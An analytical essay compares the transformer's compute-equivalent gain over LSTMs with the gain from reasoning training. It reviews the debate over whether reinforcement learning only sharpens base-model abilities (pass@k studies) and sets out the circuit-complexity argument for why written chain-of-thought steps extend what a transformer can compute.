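Gundlach and colleagues subtracted 1.9 from every loss, their estimate of the part that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. They fitted the rest as a power of the compute C, using aC^(−α) for LSTMs and bC^(−β) for transformers. They found that α is 0.067 and β is 0.093, so the transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases.

Suppose an LSTM uses compute C, and let C_T be the compute with which a transformer reaches the same loss. Setting the two losses equal gives

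$$b\,C_T^{-\beta}=a\,C^{-\alpha}\quad\Rightarrow\quad C_T=\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\beta}C^{\alpha/\beta}$$

and the gain is the ratio of the two amounts of compute:

$$\frac{C}{C_T}=\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta}C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

The gain grows with scale because β is larger than α. If they were equal, the last exponent would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale. Here the exponent is about 0.28, so every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the gain.

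One can also start from the transformer's compute and ask how much more an LSTM would need. The exponent is then β/α − 1, or about 0.39, and the answers are larger. With the fitted values for modern transformers (a = 39.7 and b = 86.2), the two questions give:

| Training compute, in operations | An LSTM has this much: a transformer needs | A transformer has this much: an LSTM needs |
|---|---|---|
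| 10¹⁶ | 7x less | 15x more |
| 10¹⁹ | 49x less | 220x more |
| 10²² | 340x less | 3,200x more |

Ho and Berg asked the question in the right-hand column about reasoning. The 352x figure is much smaller than the last entry in that column, mainly because it describes early transformers, which developers trained on too little data for their size. Developers corrected this imbalance in 2022.

### Progress measured against what?

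When an algorithm's gain depends on scale, the choice of reference algorithm can decide whether progress looks exponential or absent. Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer who trains the same transformer design, with mixture-of-experts, using more compute each year. Measured against an ordinary transformer, the design has a constant gain of 2x. Measured against an LSTM, its gain rises by about 63% a year. Both measurements are correct, but the second would suggest that methods were improving fast even though the design had not changed.

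*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), J. Tillman's essay for the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the size of this effect. In the first version of Gundlach's results, methods improved 21,400x from 2017 to 2025. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, the improvement would have been 155x, most of it from the transformer. Tillman adds that newer studies found that the gains from mixture-of-experts also grow with compute, so even the constant 2x in the example is doubtful.

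In the February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho largely accepted the point, writing that the results lend considerable weight to the idea that a few scale-dependent changes explain much of the measured progress. If so, the 2024 study underestimated the transformer's contribution and overestimated that of later inventions.

### How far to trust the large figures

The 352x figure is an extrapolation from very small models. Gundlach's transformers had at most 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, about five orders of magnitude below the leading runs of 2023. Ho called a similar extrapolation heroic and pointed out that the rate at which the gain grows might change with scale.

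Small changes to the exponents have huge effects over such a distance. In their revised paper, Gundlach and colleagues put total progress in methods by 2023 at 3,360x, then varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way. When they required the curve to match the loss they had measured at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x, a factor of 74. Without that requirement, it ranged from 17x to 2,160,000x, but this range is less informative because it includes curves that miss the measured results.

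The choice of LSTM matters too. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain one-layer design with a recipe from 2017, after finding that two layers did worse at every size. Turning off dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training, cut the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9, a large improvement from one setting. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for transformers and very little time on those for large LSTMs. The team concedes that better settings could narrow the gap or change how it grows.

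xLSTM, a modern redesign of the LSTM, also does much better. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that it reaches a lower loss than a transformer at every compute budget tested. Its recurrent step takes less compute than attention, so the same budget can train a larger model. The 352x figure therefore describes the transformer's lead over the recurrent networks of 2017 and may not apply to recurrence in general. The transformer was still an advance at the time, since xLSTM arrived years later, but xLSTM's results suggest that researchers would eventually have found another way to make progress without the transformer.

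The models trained on passages of only 128 tokens, perhaps a hundred words, which probably hurt the transformer because its great strength is drawing on text far back. Ho and colleagues warn that tests on longer passages might show a larger gain from the transformer. But Gundlach's team also let each LSTM learn from its errors over only 32 tokens at a time, which may have held it back.

Counting operations also leaves out the time that parallel training saves. Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models to greater compute, and in discussing their 7.2x figure they note that the transformer may have allowed developers to use that compute productively. Compute-equivalent gains do not include this contribution, which may have been the transformer's largest.

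The evidence that the gain grows with scale is stronger than the evidence for any particular figure. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers also improve faster than LSTMs as speech models grow. But Bansal and colleagues found little difference between designs in how quickly loss falls with more data. I put most weight on the 29x figure, which comes from a scale Gundlach's team tested, and treat 352x as a sign that the true figure at large scale could be much higher.

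### Setting 10x beside 29x or 352x

Gundlach's figures come from the loss and Ho and Berg's from benchmark scores, and neither calculation works for the other advance, so the transformer's apparent lead in these figures does not settle the matter. Nobody has trained an LSTM large enough to do better than guessing on PhD-level science questions, so there is no curve of LSTM scores from which to calculate the transformer's gain. A loss-based calculation might give reasoning training a gain of only 1x.

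The simplest way to compare the two gains is to assume that an LSTM and a transformer with equal loss would get equal benchmark scores. The transformer's gain would then be the same whether measured by loss or by benchmark scores. This assumption probably favours the LSTM, because two models can have the same average loss on short passages while only one of them can find a detail thirty pages back. Under this assumption, reasoning training comes out slightly ahead if Ho's 7.2x is used for the transformer, but behind if any of Gundlach's figures are used, except those for the smallest models.

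The comparison also depends on how old each advance was when it was measured. Ho and Berg measured reasoning training when it was new, against the best models of the day. The closest equivalents for the transformer are the 9x figure over GNMT and the extrapolated 77x figure at 2017 compute. The 352x figure describes the transformer six years after its invention, an age reasoning training has not yet reached.

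### Does the reasoning gain grow too?

If the gain grows with compute, the 10x may be an early measurement of something much larger. Tillman thinks it probably does, but found no study that measures the gain at different amounts of compute. The indirect evidence points to some growth. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce, and Tillman also mentions findings that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Epoch AI also cites work by Khatri and colleagues (2025) in which better reinforcement learning methods changed the slope of the training curve, but that concerns the compute used in reinforcement learning and doesn't show how the gain depends on pretraining.

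A controlled experiment would be difficult because reasoning training comes after several other stages, each with its own choices of data and method. A researcher would have to hold many more things constant than Gundlach's team did. Tillman also suspects that reasoning training helps most on problems unlike those in the training set, and knows of no agreed way to measure that. Forethought nevertheless describes reasoning training as probably the greatest single leap in AI performance of the last few years, in an essay that accepts Gundlach's main findings about the transformer.

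### Efficiency or new abilities

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used Gundlach's results to retell the history of language models in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). In his account, replacing the LSTM with the transformer made a huge difference that grows with scale. All other improvements to the core learning method since 2018 probably add up to less than 10x, apart from the 2022 correction to the balance of model size and data.

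As a check, Byrnes took nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving might come from cheaper hardware (6x), better learning methods (5x), software that uses the hardware better (2.5x) and better data (8x). The split is a guess, and Byrnes admits to having no experience of training language models, but it shows how costs could fall this far without many new algorithms.

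Byrnes gives no figure for the gain from reasoning training, grouping it with tools and image input as changes that are important but "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". One commenter objected that it can be quantified, because a small model with reasoning training matches a larger one without it. The commenter also argued that it had made advanced mathematics, programming and tool use possible, which had been "far out of reach" for GPT-3 and GPT-4. Byrnes replied that the post was about claims of steadily rising efficiency and was not meant to play down other advances. Gundlach added that reinforcement learning was important but fell outside the paper's period, which ends in 2023.

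The commenter's second argument is the more serious challenge to the case for the transformer. If a task really was out of reach for non-reasoning models, as Chollet argued for the ARC puzzles, the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value, which Gundlach's definition allows. Comparing 10x with 352x would then be pointless. But GPT-4o already solved some AIME problems, so contest mathematics was not wholly out of reach, and nobody has trained a non-reasoning model large enough to show where its scores would level off. The transformer also added abilities of this kind. An LSTM's running summary has a fixed size, so beyond a certain length of text, no amount of training will let it recall every detail.

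### What reasoning training owes to the transformer

Another argument for the transformer, which does not rely on these estimates, is that reasoning modes depended on it. Reasoning training works only on a model that already gets some answers right, and the models that made it practical were transformers. By Gundlach's fits, an LSTM as good as one of the leading base models would have needed an unaffordable amount of compute. The transformer had already been in use for seven years before o1, including in translation and the first version of ChatGPT.

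There are two good replies. First, reasoning training needs a strong base model, but xLSTM suggests that the model need not be a transformer, even if it was one in 2024. Second, every advance depends on earlier ones. The transformer would have been of little use without processors that can do thousands of calculations at once, but few people give those processors the credit for it.

Removing each advance in turn does not divide the credit either. Gundlach and colleagues tried this with the changes that separate an LSTM from a modern transformer. Multiplying the separate effects predicted a gain of 21.7x, but together the changes gave only 7.9x. They compare removing one change to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might then run worse than a Model T because its other parts were designed for a different engine. Today's reasoning models would do very badly if they lost either the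 transformer or reasoning training, and adding up the two losses would count much of the same ability twice. However, the transformer was valuable without reasoning training, while reasoning training needed a capable pretrained model to start from.

### Beyond language

The transformer also spread far outside language, and gains measured on English text don't include its effect there. Vision models cut an image into patches and treat them much like tokens. OpenAI's Whisper, which transcribes speech, is a transformer, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, relies heavily on attention. In several of these fields, the transformer or its attention mechanism displaced designs that specialists had refined for years.

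Reasoning training has begun to spread as well. DeepLearning.AI's *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry* describes ThinkAct, a robot-control model that earned rewards for reaching a goal position. It did roughly 8% better on robotics tasks than models that act without reasoning first, such as OpenVLA. That improvement is useful but modest compared with the transformer's dominance of whole fields. The transformer has had nine years to spread and reasoning training only two, so the comparison may change. For now, the transformer's clearest advantage is its breadth across kinds of data, and that advantage holds whichever estimate of the compute-equivalent gain is right.

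## The case that reasoning training only draws out what the base model can already do

The estimates compared so far mostly measure how well a model does with one attempt at each problem, so they leave open whether a reasoning model can solve anything its base model couldn't. Many researchers think it mostly can't. In their view, a pretrained base model can already produce the correct solutions, but it does so rarely, among many wrong ones. Reasoning training makes it produce them often and adds no new ones. If this is right, the ability comes from pretraining, and reasoning training is a good way to draw it out.

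The view fits what we know about the training, which can only reinforce right answers that the model has already written. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof by Davis and Recht that this limit applies to a family of such methods.

### Counting attempts

To test the view, researchers give both models many attempts at each problem. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nobody knows p exactly. Researchers therefore draw n answers, count the c correct ones and calculate

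$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The bottom of the fraction is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, and the top is the number of ways to choose k wrong ones, so the fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random are all wrong. With four answers, one of them right, there are six possible pairs, and three contain no right answer, so pass@2 is 50%. Putting the observed success rate of 1/4 into the simpler formula would give 44%, and its estimates are too low on average. The score on a whole test is the average over its problems.

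Reasoning training can raise a model's score when it gets one attempt at each problem but lower its score when it gets many. In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After reasoning training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
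| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is nearly three times as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it when each gets seven attempts. Training could cause this because, with 16 attempts at B in a training step, the base model gets all of them wrong 72% of the time, so B seldom contributes to the updates. Meanwhile, the updates from A change how the model responds to every problem, including B.

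### What Yue and colleagues found

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on a large scale in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, each with a version of itself trained with reinforcement learning. The tests covered programming, mathematical questions about images, and mathematics ranging from school word problems to the AIME competition.

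The trained models scored higher when given one attempt. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then passed them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition problems, and tested it on others it had not seen. After 450 training steps, its score with one attempt per problem had risen from 10.2% to 28.3%, but its score with 256 attempts (pass@256) had fallen from 69.1% to 63.9%. In another comparison, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23.

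They then used perplexity to measure how likely the base model would have been to write the trained model's solutions. Perplexity is low when a model assigns a text high probability. The trained model's solutions resembled those the base model was most likely to write. This check used only two problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the pass@k curves.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1's solutions beat its own base model at both small and large k. Yue and colleagues concluded that a student model can learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger teacher, whereas reinforcement learning keeps a model within the limits of its pretraining. They suggest this is because the space of possible texts is too large to explore blindly, so the model has to rely on its pretraining to produce anything sensible. Answers that depart far from that pretraining are mostly nonsense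 and earn no reward.

There is good evidence that these models gained little at large k, but weaker evidence that they became narrower. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, pass@256 ended within about two points of the base model on all three sets of problems. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six finished slightly above the base model, and one, Reinforce++, did so on all three sets. The clear declines came with longer training on the same few problems. Yue and colleagues leave open whether training on a larger scale could eventually enable a model to surpass its base.

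### Getting the gain without the reinforcement learning

If the base model can already reason, a little training should bring that ability out. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on just 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning, chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality. They also made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" when it began to stop early, which raised its AIME 2024 score from 50% to 57%. The model beat o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27%. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which discusses the same model, concludes that the capacity to reason is latent in the pretrained weights.

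The conclusion is plausible, because a thousand examples can hardly teach a model much mathematics. But the reasoning in those examples came from a stronger model, Google's Gemini, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that a later version used R1's instead. So s1 is a case of distillation, which Yue and colleagues count as adding something new. The two arguments are in some tension, because if 1,000 solutions from a stronger model only draw out what a model already has, then a distilled model's better pass@k curve may not show new ability either.

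*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) used no training. A language model assigns a probability p(x) to every complete answer x. Karan and Du sampled answers in proportion to p(x)⁴, so an answer twice as probable as another was 16 times as likely to be sampled. If reasoning training only makes the base model's more probable answers even more probable, this sampling method should have much the same effect.

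Sharpening whole answers differs from lowering the temperature, the usual setting for making a model less random, because temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose the first token can be *a*, which leads to a single answer with probability 40%, or *b*, which leads to two answers with probability 30% each. If sharpening means raising probabilities to the fourth power, applying it to the first token alone picks *b* about 84% of the time (0.4⁴ against 0.6⁴), while applying it to whole answers picks *a* about 61% of the time (0.4⁴ against 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴). Sharpening whole answers can therefore favour a step that has only one good continuation, which hard problems often require.

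No one can list all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximated the sharpened probabilities. Their program repeatedly picks a random point in the text, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps either the new version or the old one, depending largely on the probability the base model assigns to each. This takes about nine times as many tokens as writing one answer. The method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% for reinforcement learning. On HumanEval, a programming test outside the subject of the training, the sampling method scored 57.3% and reinforcement learning scored 53.7%.

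These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. Lowering the temperature alone reached 69.0% on MATH500, so two-thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning came from removing randomness, which developers can do without any training. The trained model was also a poor example of a reasoning model, since its answers averaged 671 tokens, against 600 for the base model and thousands for R1.

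Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried the same sampling method on harder problems. On 120 AIME problems, reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model's score from 10.0% to 19.3%, but the sampling method did no better overall than always taking the most probable next token. On MATH500, the sampling method recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from training, depending on the model. This is partly because their base models already ran at a reduced temperature, which left less randomness to remove.

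In a hybrid of the two models, the base model wrote the solution, and the trained model supplied a token only where their first choices differed. That happened at about 4% of positions, yet the hybrid recovered 90% of the gain. Most of the useful changes were ordinary words. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain with no further help. But mechanically copying the trained model's habit of writing "Wait", by inserting it at fixed kinds of places, cut the score from 10% to 4.5%.

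This supports a good part of the view. A base model can write nearly all of a successful solution, and at 256 attempts it roughly matched the trained model, 61.6% to 61.4%. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports a similar finding, that training changed the final choice of tokens but left the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. But the few tokens from the trained model redirected everything that followed, and Zhang, Lu and colleagues could not find them with any of the fixed rules they tried. Mathematical ability depends in large part on knowing where to pause and what to check.

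### Lucky guesses

One objection is that pass@k gives full credit for a right answer reached by bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. A model that can rule out implausible numbers would do better.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed ahead under the stricter count on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result matters more because that exam appeared after the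 base model's training data ended. The difference was small on MATH500 and AMC23, another contest set, since the base model solved most problems with correct reasoning within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for the final answer should improve the reasoning. Let p_c be the share of chains of thought that are correct, α the chance that a correct chain ends in a right answer, and β the chance that a flawed one does. In large groups of answers, the average advantage of a correct chain is

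$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. For a flawed chain it is −p_c(α − β)/σ. As long as sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does, α exceeds β, and training makes sound chains more probable. The argument is useful, but it proves only that they become more frequent, which the other side accepts.

Yue and colleagues had foreseen the objection that the base model might reach correct answers by luck. They read its solutions to the GSM8K problems it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. For the hardest AIME problems, they found one for five out of six, leaving out one unclear case. The curves also crossed in programming, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass a whole set of tests. Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning,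 though they had it check each chain several times and read some of its verdicts themselves. That model was trained on R1's output, so it may be biased toward reasoning in R1's style. Lucky guesses probably account for some of the base model's recovery on AIME, but they can't explain the programming results.

### Problems the starting model never solved

A second objection is that the training in these experiments was too short and too narrow. In a May 2025 paper on prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), Liu and colleagues suggested that earlier studies had trained on a single subject and stopped before the model had explored much. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that with ProRL, the range of problems the model could solve kept growing on some difficult programming tasks and some unfamiliar ones, but levelled off on others. According to Wen and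 colleagues, Liu's team also acknowledged some loss at large k.

A model can gain and lose the ability to solve problems in the same training run. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems while they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early in training. Later, a larger number of solvable problems became unsolvable, so the total number the model could solve fell.

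Chen and colleagues attribute this to training on problems the model can already solve. If a model gets one of eight attempts at a problem right, and its true success rate is about 1/8, its pass@256 is already 1 − (7/8)^256, which differs from 1 only in the fifteenth decimal place. More practice on that problem can't meaningfully raise pass@256, but it makes the model's answers more alike. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, the average score on two tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem and fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256.

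When they trained only on problems that went unsolved in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. Their method, unlike DeepSeek's, penalises each wrong answer outright, so the model can learn what to avoid even when there is no right answer to reinforce. The base model may already have been capable of some of the newly solved problems, because a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. These experiments also used only one small model and one training set.

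Larger runs have produced clearer gains, at least in programming. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 36-billion-parameter ByteDance model on about 10,000 contest problems, with answers of up to 90,000 tokens. They tested it on 456 problems from leading programming competitions, with 256 attempts at each. The model solved about 57% to 59% of the problems at least once before reinforcement learning and about 73% afterwards. The trained model also wrote longer answers, but it stayed ahead when they compared the two at equal numbers of tokens.

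The same project contains an example of pure sharpening. Before training the model to write programs, the team trained it to judge whether a given program was correct. This raised the model's success rate at writing programs from about 20% to 26% when it had one attempt, but made practically no difference when it had 256. The later training on writing programs, also by reinforcement learning, did extend what the model could do.

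*AuXSpec* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications of what a program should do. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 96.3% of 300 problems within 256 attempts, compared with 85.7% before that training. The trained model solved more problems within eight attempts than the earlier one did within 256.

*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) uses a helpful way of looking at such results, which is to sort the problems by which model can solve them. Here are two small comparisons from Yue and colleagues beside the one from *AuXSpec*:

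| Task | Both models solve | Only the starting model solves | Only the trained model solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 7B model | 19 | 4 | 0 |
| Sample of programming problems, 7B model | 19 | 4 | 1 |
| Program specifications, 27B model | 256 | 1 | 33 |

The last row looks like a different phenomenon, but this is uncertain, partly because both of the larger studies started reinforcement learning from a model that had already learned from example solutions. A raw base model might have had a wider range and found some of the 33. However, Yue and colleagues also started from models trained on example solutions in their programming tests and got the opposite result, so the starting model can't be the whole explanation. The amount of training and the length of the answers are more likely causes.

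*KARL* (2026) reports that in a search task, a trained model's best result from two attempts beat the base model's best from 16. This is less convincing than it sounds, because 16 attempts are few by the standard of this debate. Yue and colleagues saw base models catch up only after tens or hundreds. The largest training runs don't settle the question either. The leading companies don't publish the base versions of their best models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on them.

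### What "already there" can mean

A language model gives every token some probability, however small, so it gives some probability to every possible answer. Strictly speaking, then, no training could add an answer. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough attempts, even random tokens would spell out a correct solution. "Already in the base model" therefore has to mean that the model can produce the answer within some practical number of attempts, such as 256 or 1,024, and the number chosen affects which answers count.

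Training could still produce new solutions by combining steps the base model already knows. If a solution has ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, it would write the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts. If practice on easier problems raised each step to 90%, the solution would appear 35% of the time. Training would only have made the model take those steps more often, but for practical purposes the complete solution would be new.

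*Primitives and Paths* (2026) distinguishes mastering the separate steps from sometimes reaching a full solution. In its experiments on artificial tasks, reinforcement learning helped only models that already reached some full solutions, and mastering the steps wasn't enough. When the researchers first taught a model to combine steps, it began to succeed, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains. The paper argues that the question of whether such training creates new abilities has no general answer, because it depends on what the model can do beforehand. The *Reward Modeling* survey describes a similar consensus that training sharpens what a model already does well and may unlock something new near the edge of its competence.

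Factual questions are a useful contrast to mathematics and programming, because a model usually can't work out an obscure fact from smaller steps. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning made models much better at answering trivia questions in a few attempts, but their lead over the models without that training kept shrinking as the number of attempts approached 256. The training made facts the models already held easier to recall and added few new ones. The same conclusion is much less secure for mathematics and programming, where a model can combine smaller steps to reach an answer.

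### Whether it matters

A rise from 2% to 90% changes what people can use a model for, even if the model has gained no new abilities. At 2%, a user would need 114 attempts to have a 90% chance of seeing one right answer, and would then have to pick it out. pass@k doesn't measure the difficulty of that second step. Zhang, Guo and colleagues found that an early version of their final system solved about 54% of the problems at least once in eight attempts, but got only 43% to 48% right when it had to choose among its own programs, depending on how often it checked each one. Many attempts by a base model are a real, if expensive, alternative to reasoning training where a computer can check the answers, but not for most other work.

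Ho and Berg's tenfold estimate doesn't depend on this dispute, because o1's benchmark scores would be the same even if GPT-4o could produce all of its solutions given enough attempts. The dispute matters more for Chollet's claim that o3 differed in kind from earlier models. If a base model reaches the same answers within a few hundred attempts, the models differ in reliability rather than in kind.

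If Yue and colleagues are right, the base model's score with many attempts is also a ceiling on what reinforcement learning can achieve. In their experiments, models trained with the six algorithms were still well below it, scoring 24% to 28% with one attempt on the unseen Omni-MATH problems, against 69% for the base model with 256. Once models reached the ceiling, developers would have to improve pretraining again to make further gains. That would be a strong reason to rank the transformer higher, because its great contribution was to pretraining. But the programming results of 2026 suggest that the ceiling can move, and the theorems that AI systems proved that year are hard to reconcile with a low one.

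## What writing out steps lets a transformer compute

There is also a mathematical argument, based on the written steps rather than the training, that reasoning modes differ in kind from what came before. A transformer puts every token through the same fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. Some problems seem to need a longer sequence of operations than those layers can perform, because each operation depends on the result of the previous one. A model can work through such a problem in order by writing down intermediate results, since each token it writes becomes input for another pass through all the layers. When the model answers, chain of thought therefore restores the sequential computation that the transformer gave up by dropping recurrence.

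### The limit on a single pass

Complexity theorists study such limits with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the longest path from an input to the output, which determines how long the circuit takes if its gates work in parallel. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays the same for inputs of any length and a size that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority (whether at least half of the inputs are on), and each can have any number of inputs. Even sorting and multiplying long numbers are in TC⁰.

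A transformer that answers immediately is much like such a circuit, because each layer processes all the tokens in parallel. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without chain of thought inside TC⁰. The usual proof lets the precision of the transformer's numbers grow slowly with the length of the input. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the precision fixed and rounds after every addition, as real hardware does. This gives a tighter limit, a class of circuits that have no majority gates and can't tell whether a long string contains an even number of ones.

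The next class up is NC¹, in which gates have at most two inputs but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. Most claims that a transformer can't do something in a single pass depend on this conjecture, but *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2024 proof of limits on multi-layer transformers that needs no such assumption.

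### Five objects and eight moves

The standard example is keeping track of five objects while someone rearranges them. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) points out that following chess moves or evaluating computer code can contain the same problem. It relies on Barrington's proof from the 1980s that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. With four objects, the problem is still in TC⁰.

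Suppose the objects stand in the order ABCDE. "Swap" exchanges the first two, and "rotate" moves everything one place to the right and brings the last object to the front. The moves are swap, rotate, rotate, swap, rotate, swap, rotate, rotate. A model that writes the order after each move produces BACDE, EBACD, DEBAC, EDBAC, CEDBA, ECDBA, AECDB and finally BAECD. Each step is easy because it requires only the last order and the next move, and the steps are no harder in a list of a thousand moves than in a list of eight.

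In a single pass, the model can't go through a long list one move at a time, because it would run out of layers. It can, however, combine neighbouring moves into blocks, and then combine the blocks:

| Round | Blocks of moves | What each block does to ABCDE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | EBACD, AEBCD, AEBCD, DEABC |
| 2 | 1–4, 5–8 | EDBAC, CDAEB |
| 3 | 1–8 | BAECD |

In the last round, CDAEB means that the first place takes the object that was third, the second place takes the one that was fourth, and so on. Applying this to EDBAC gives BAECD, the same answer as before. Eight moves take three rounds, 1,024 moves take ten, and about a million take twenty. If each round needs a layer, a network with a fixed number of layers can't handle lists beyond some length. And if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no method lets a fixed number of layers handle lists of every length unless the network is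 enormous.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found that transformers trained on such rearrangements consistently learned either a version of this method or a variant with a shortcut. In the variant, the model first works out whether the total rearrangement is odd or even, which rules out half of the 120 possible orders.

The example also shows a weakness in the argument, because each extra round doubles the length of list a model can handle, so a hundred layers could in principle handle a list longer than any text ever written. The limit is more serious for problems that nobody knows how to split into blocks. One is repeated squaring, which means squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by another number, and repeating the process with the result. Cryptographers conjecture that, for suitably chosen numbers, no amount of parallel hardware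 can do this much faster than doing the squarings one at a time. If so, doubling the number of layers would only roughly double the number of squarings a model could do in a single pass.

### Matching experiments

Trained networks fall well short of what the theory allows. Merrill and colleagues trained several designs on a version of the five-object problem and recorded how many layers each needed to get 90% of the test sequences right. A one-layer recurrent network handled every sequence length they tried, while transformers needed more layers as the sequences grew. Transformers also needed extra layers for a related problem that is in TC⁰, so the theory alone doesn't explain their difficulty.

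The same paper found the same weakness in Mamba and S4, newer designs that look recurrent but can still be trained in parallel. A small change to S4 removed the weakness, at least on this task, so writing out steps is not the only way to restore recurrence.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on the five-object problem with and without written steps. Without the steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing one object out of five. Only the models that wrote the intermediate orders did well. These models also had every intermediate answer in their training data. To test whether that explained the result, Li and colleagues trained other models to predict the same answers without being able to read them back. Those models didn't solve the problem, so the benefit came from feeding the results back in. For repeated squaring, a transformer with written steps needed only a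 single layer.

All of these were small networks trained on one task. For a larger model, *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* mentions that the success rate of Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, fell by a factor of two to three with each additional operation in a chain. That fits the theory, but the same decline could occur if the model simply had some chance of making a mistake at each operation.

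### What more steps add

Extra tokens alone are not enough. At any token, the fifth layer can read only what the fourth layer computed for that token and earlier ones, so no sequence of operations within a pass can be longer than the number of layers. Writing a token returns a result from the top layer to the bottom, where the sequence can continue. Li and colleagues argue that a row of dots did not help in the 2022 prompting experiments because the dots added tokens but carried no results.

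Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much power a given number of steps adds. Let n be the length of the input and t the number of steps, which may depend on n. CoT(t) is the class of problems that some transformer can solve in t steps, and TIME(t) is the class that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can solve in time proportional to t. Then

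$$\mathrm{TIME}(t)\subseteq\mathrm{CoT}(t)\subseteq\widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t^2+n^2)$$

where the tilde means that the bound ignores logarithmic factors.

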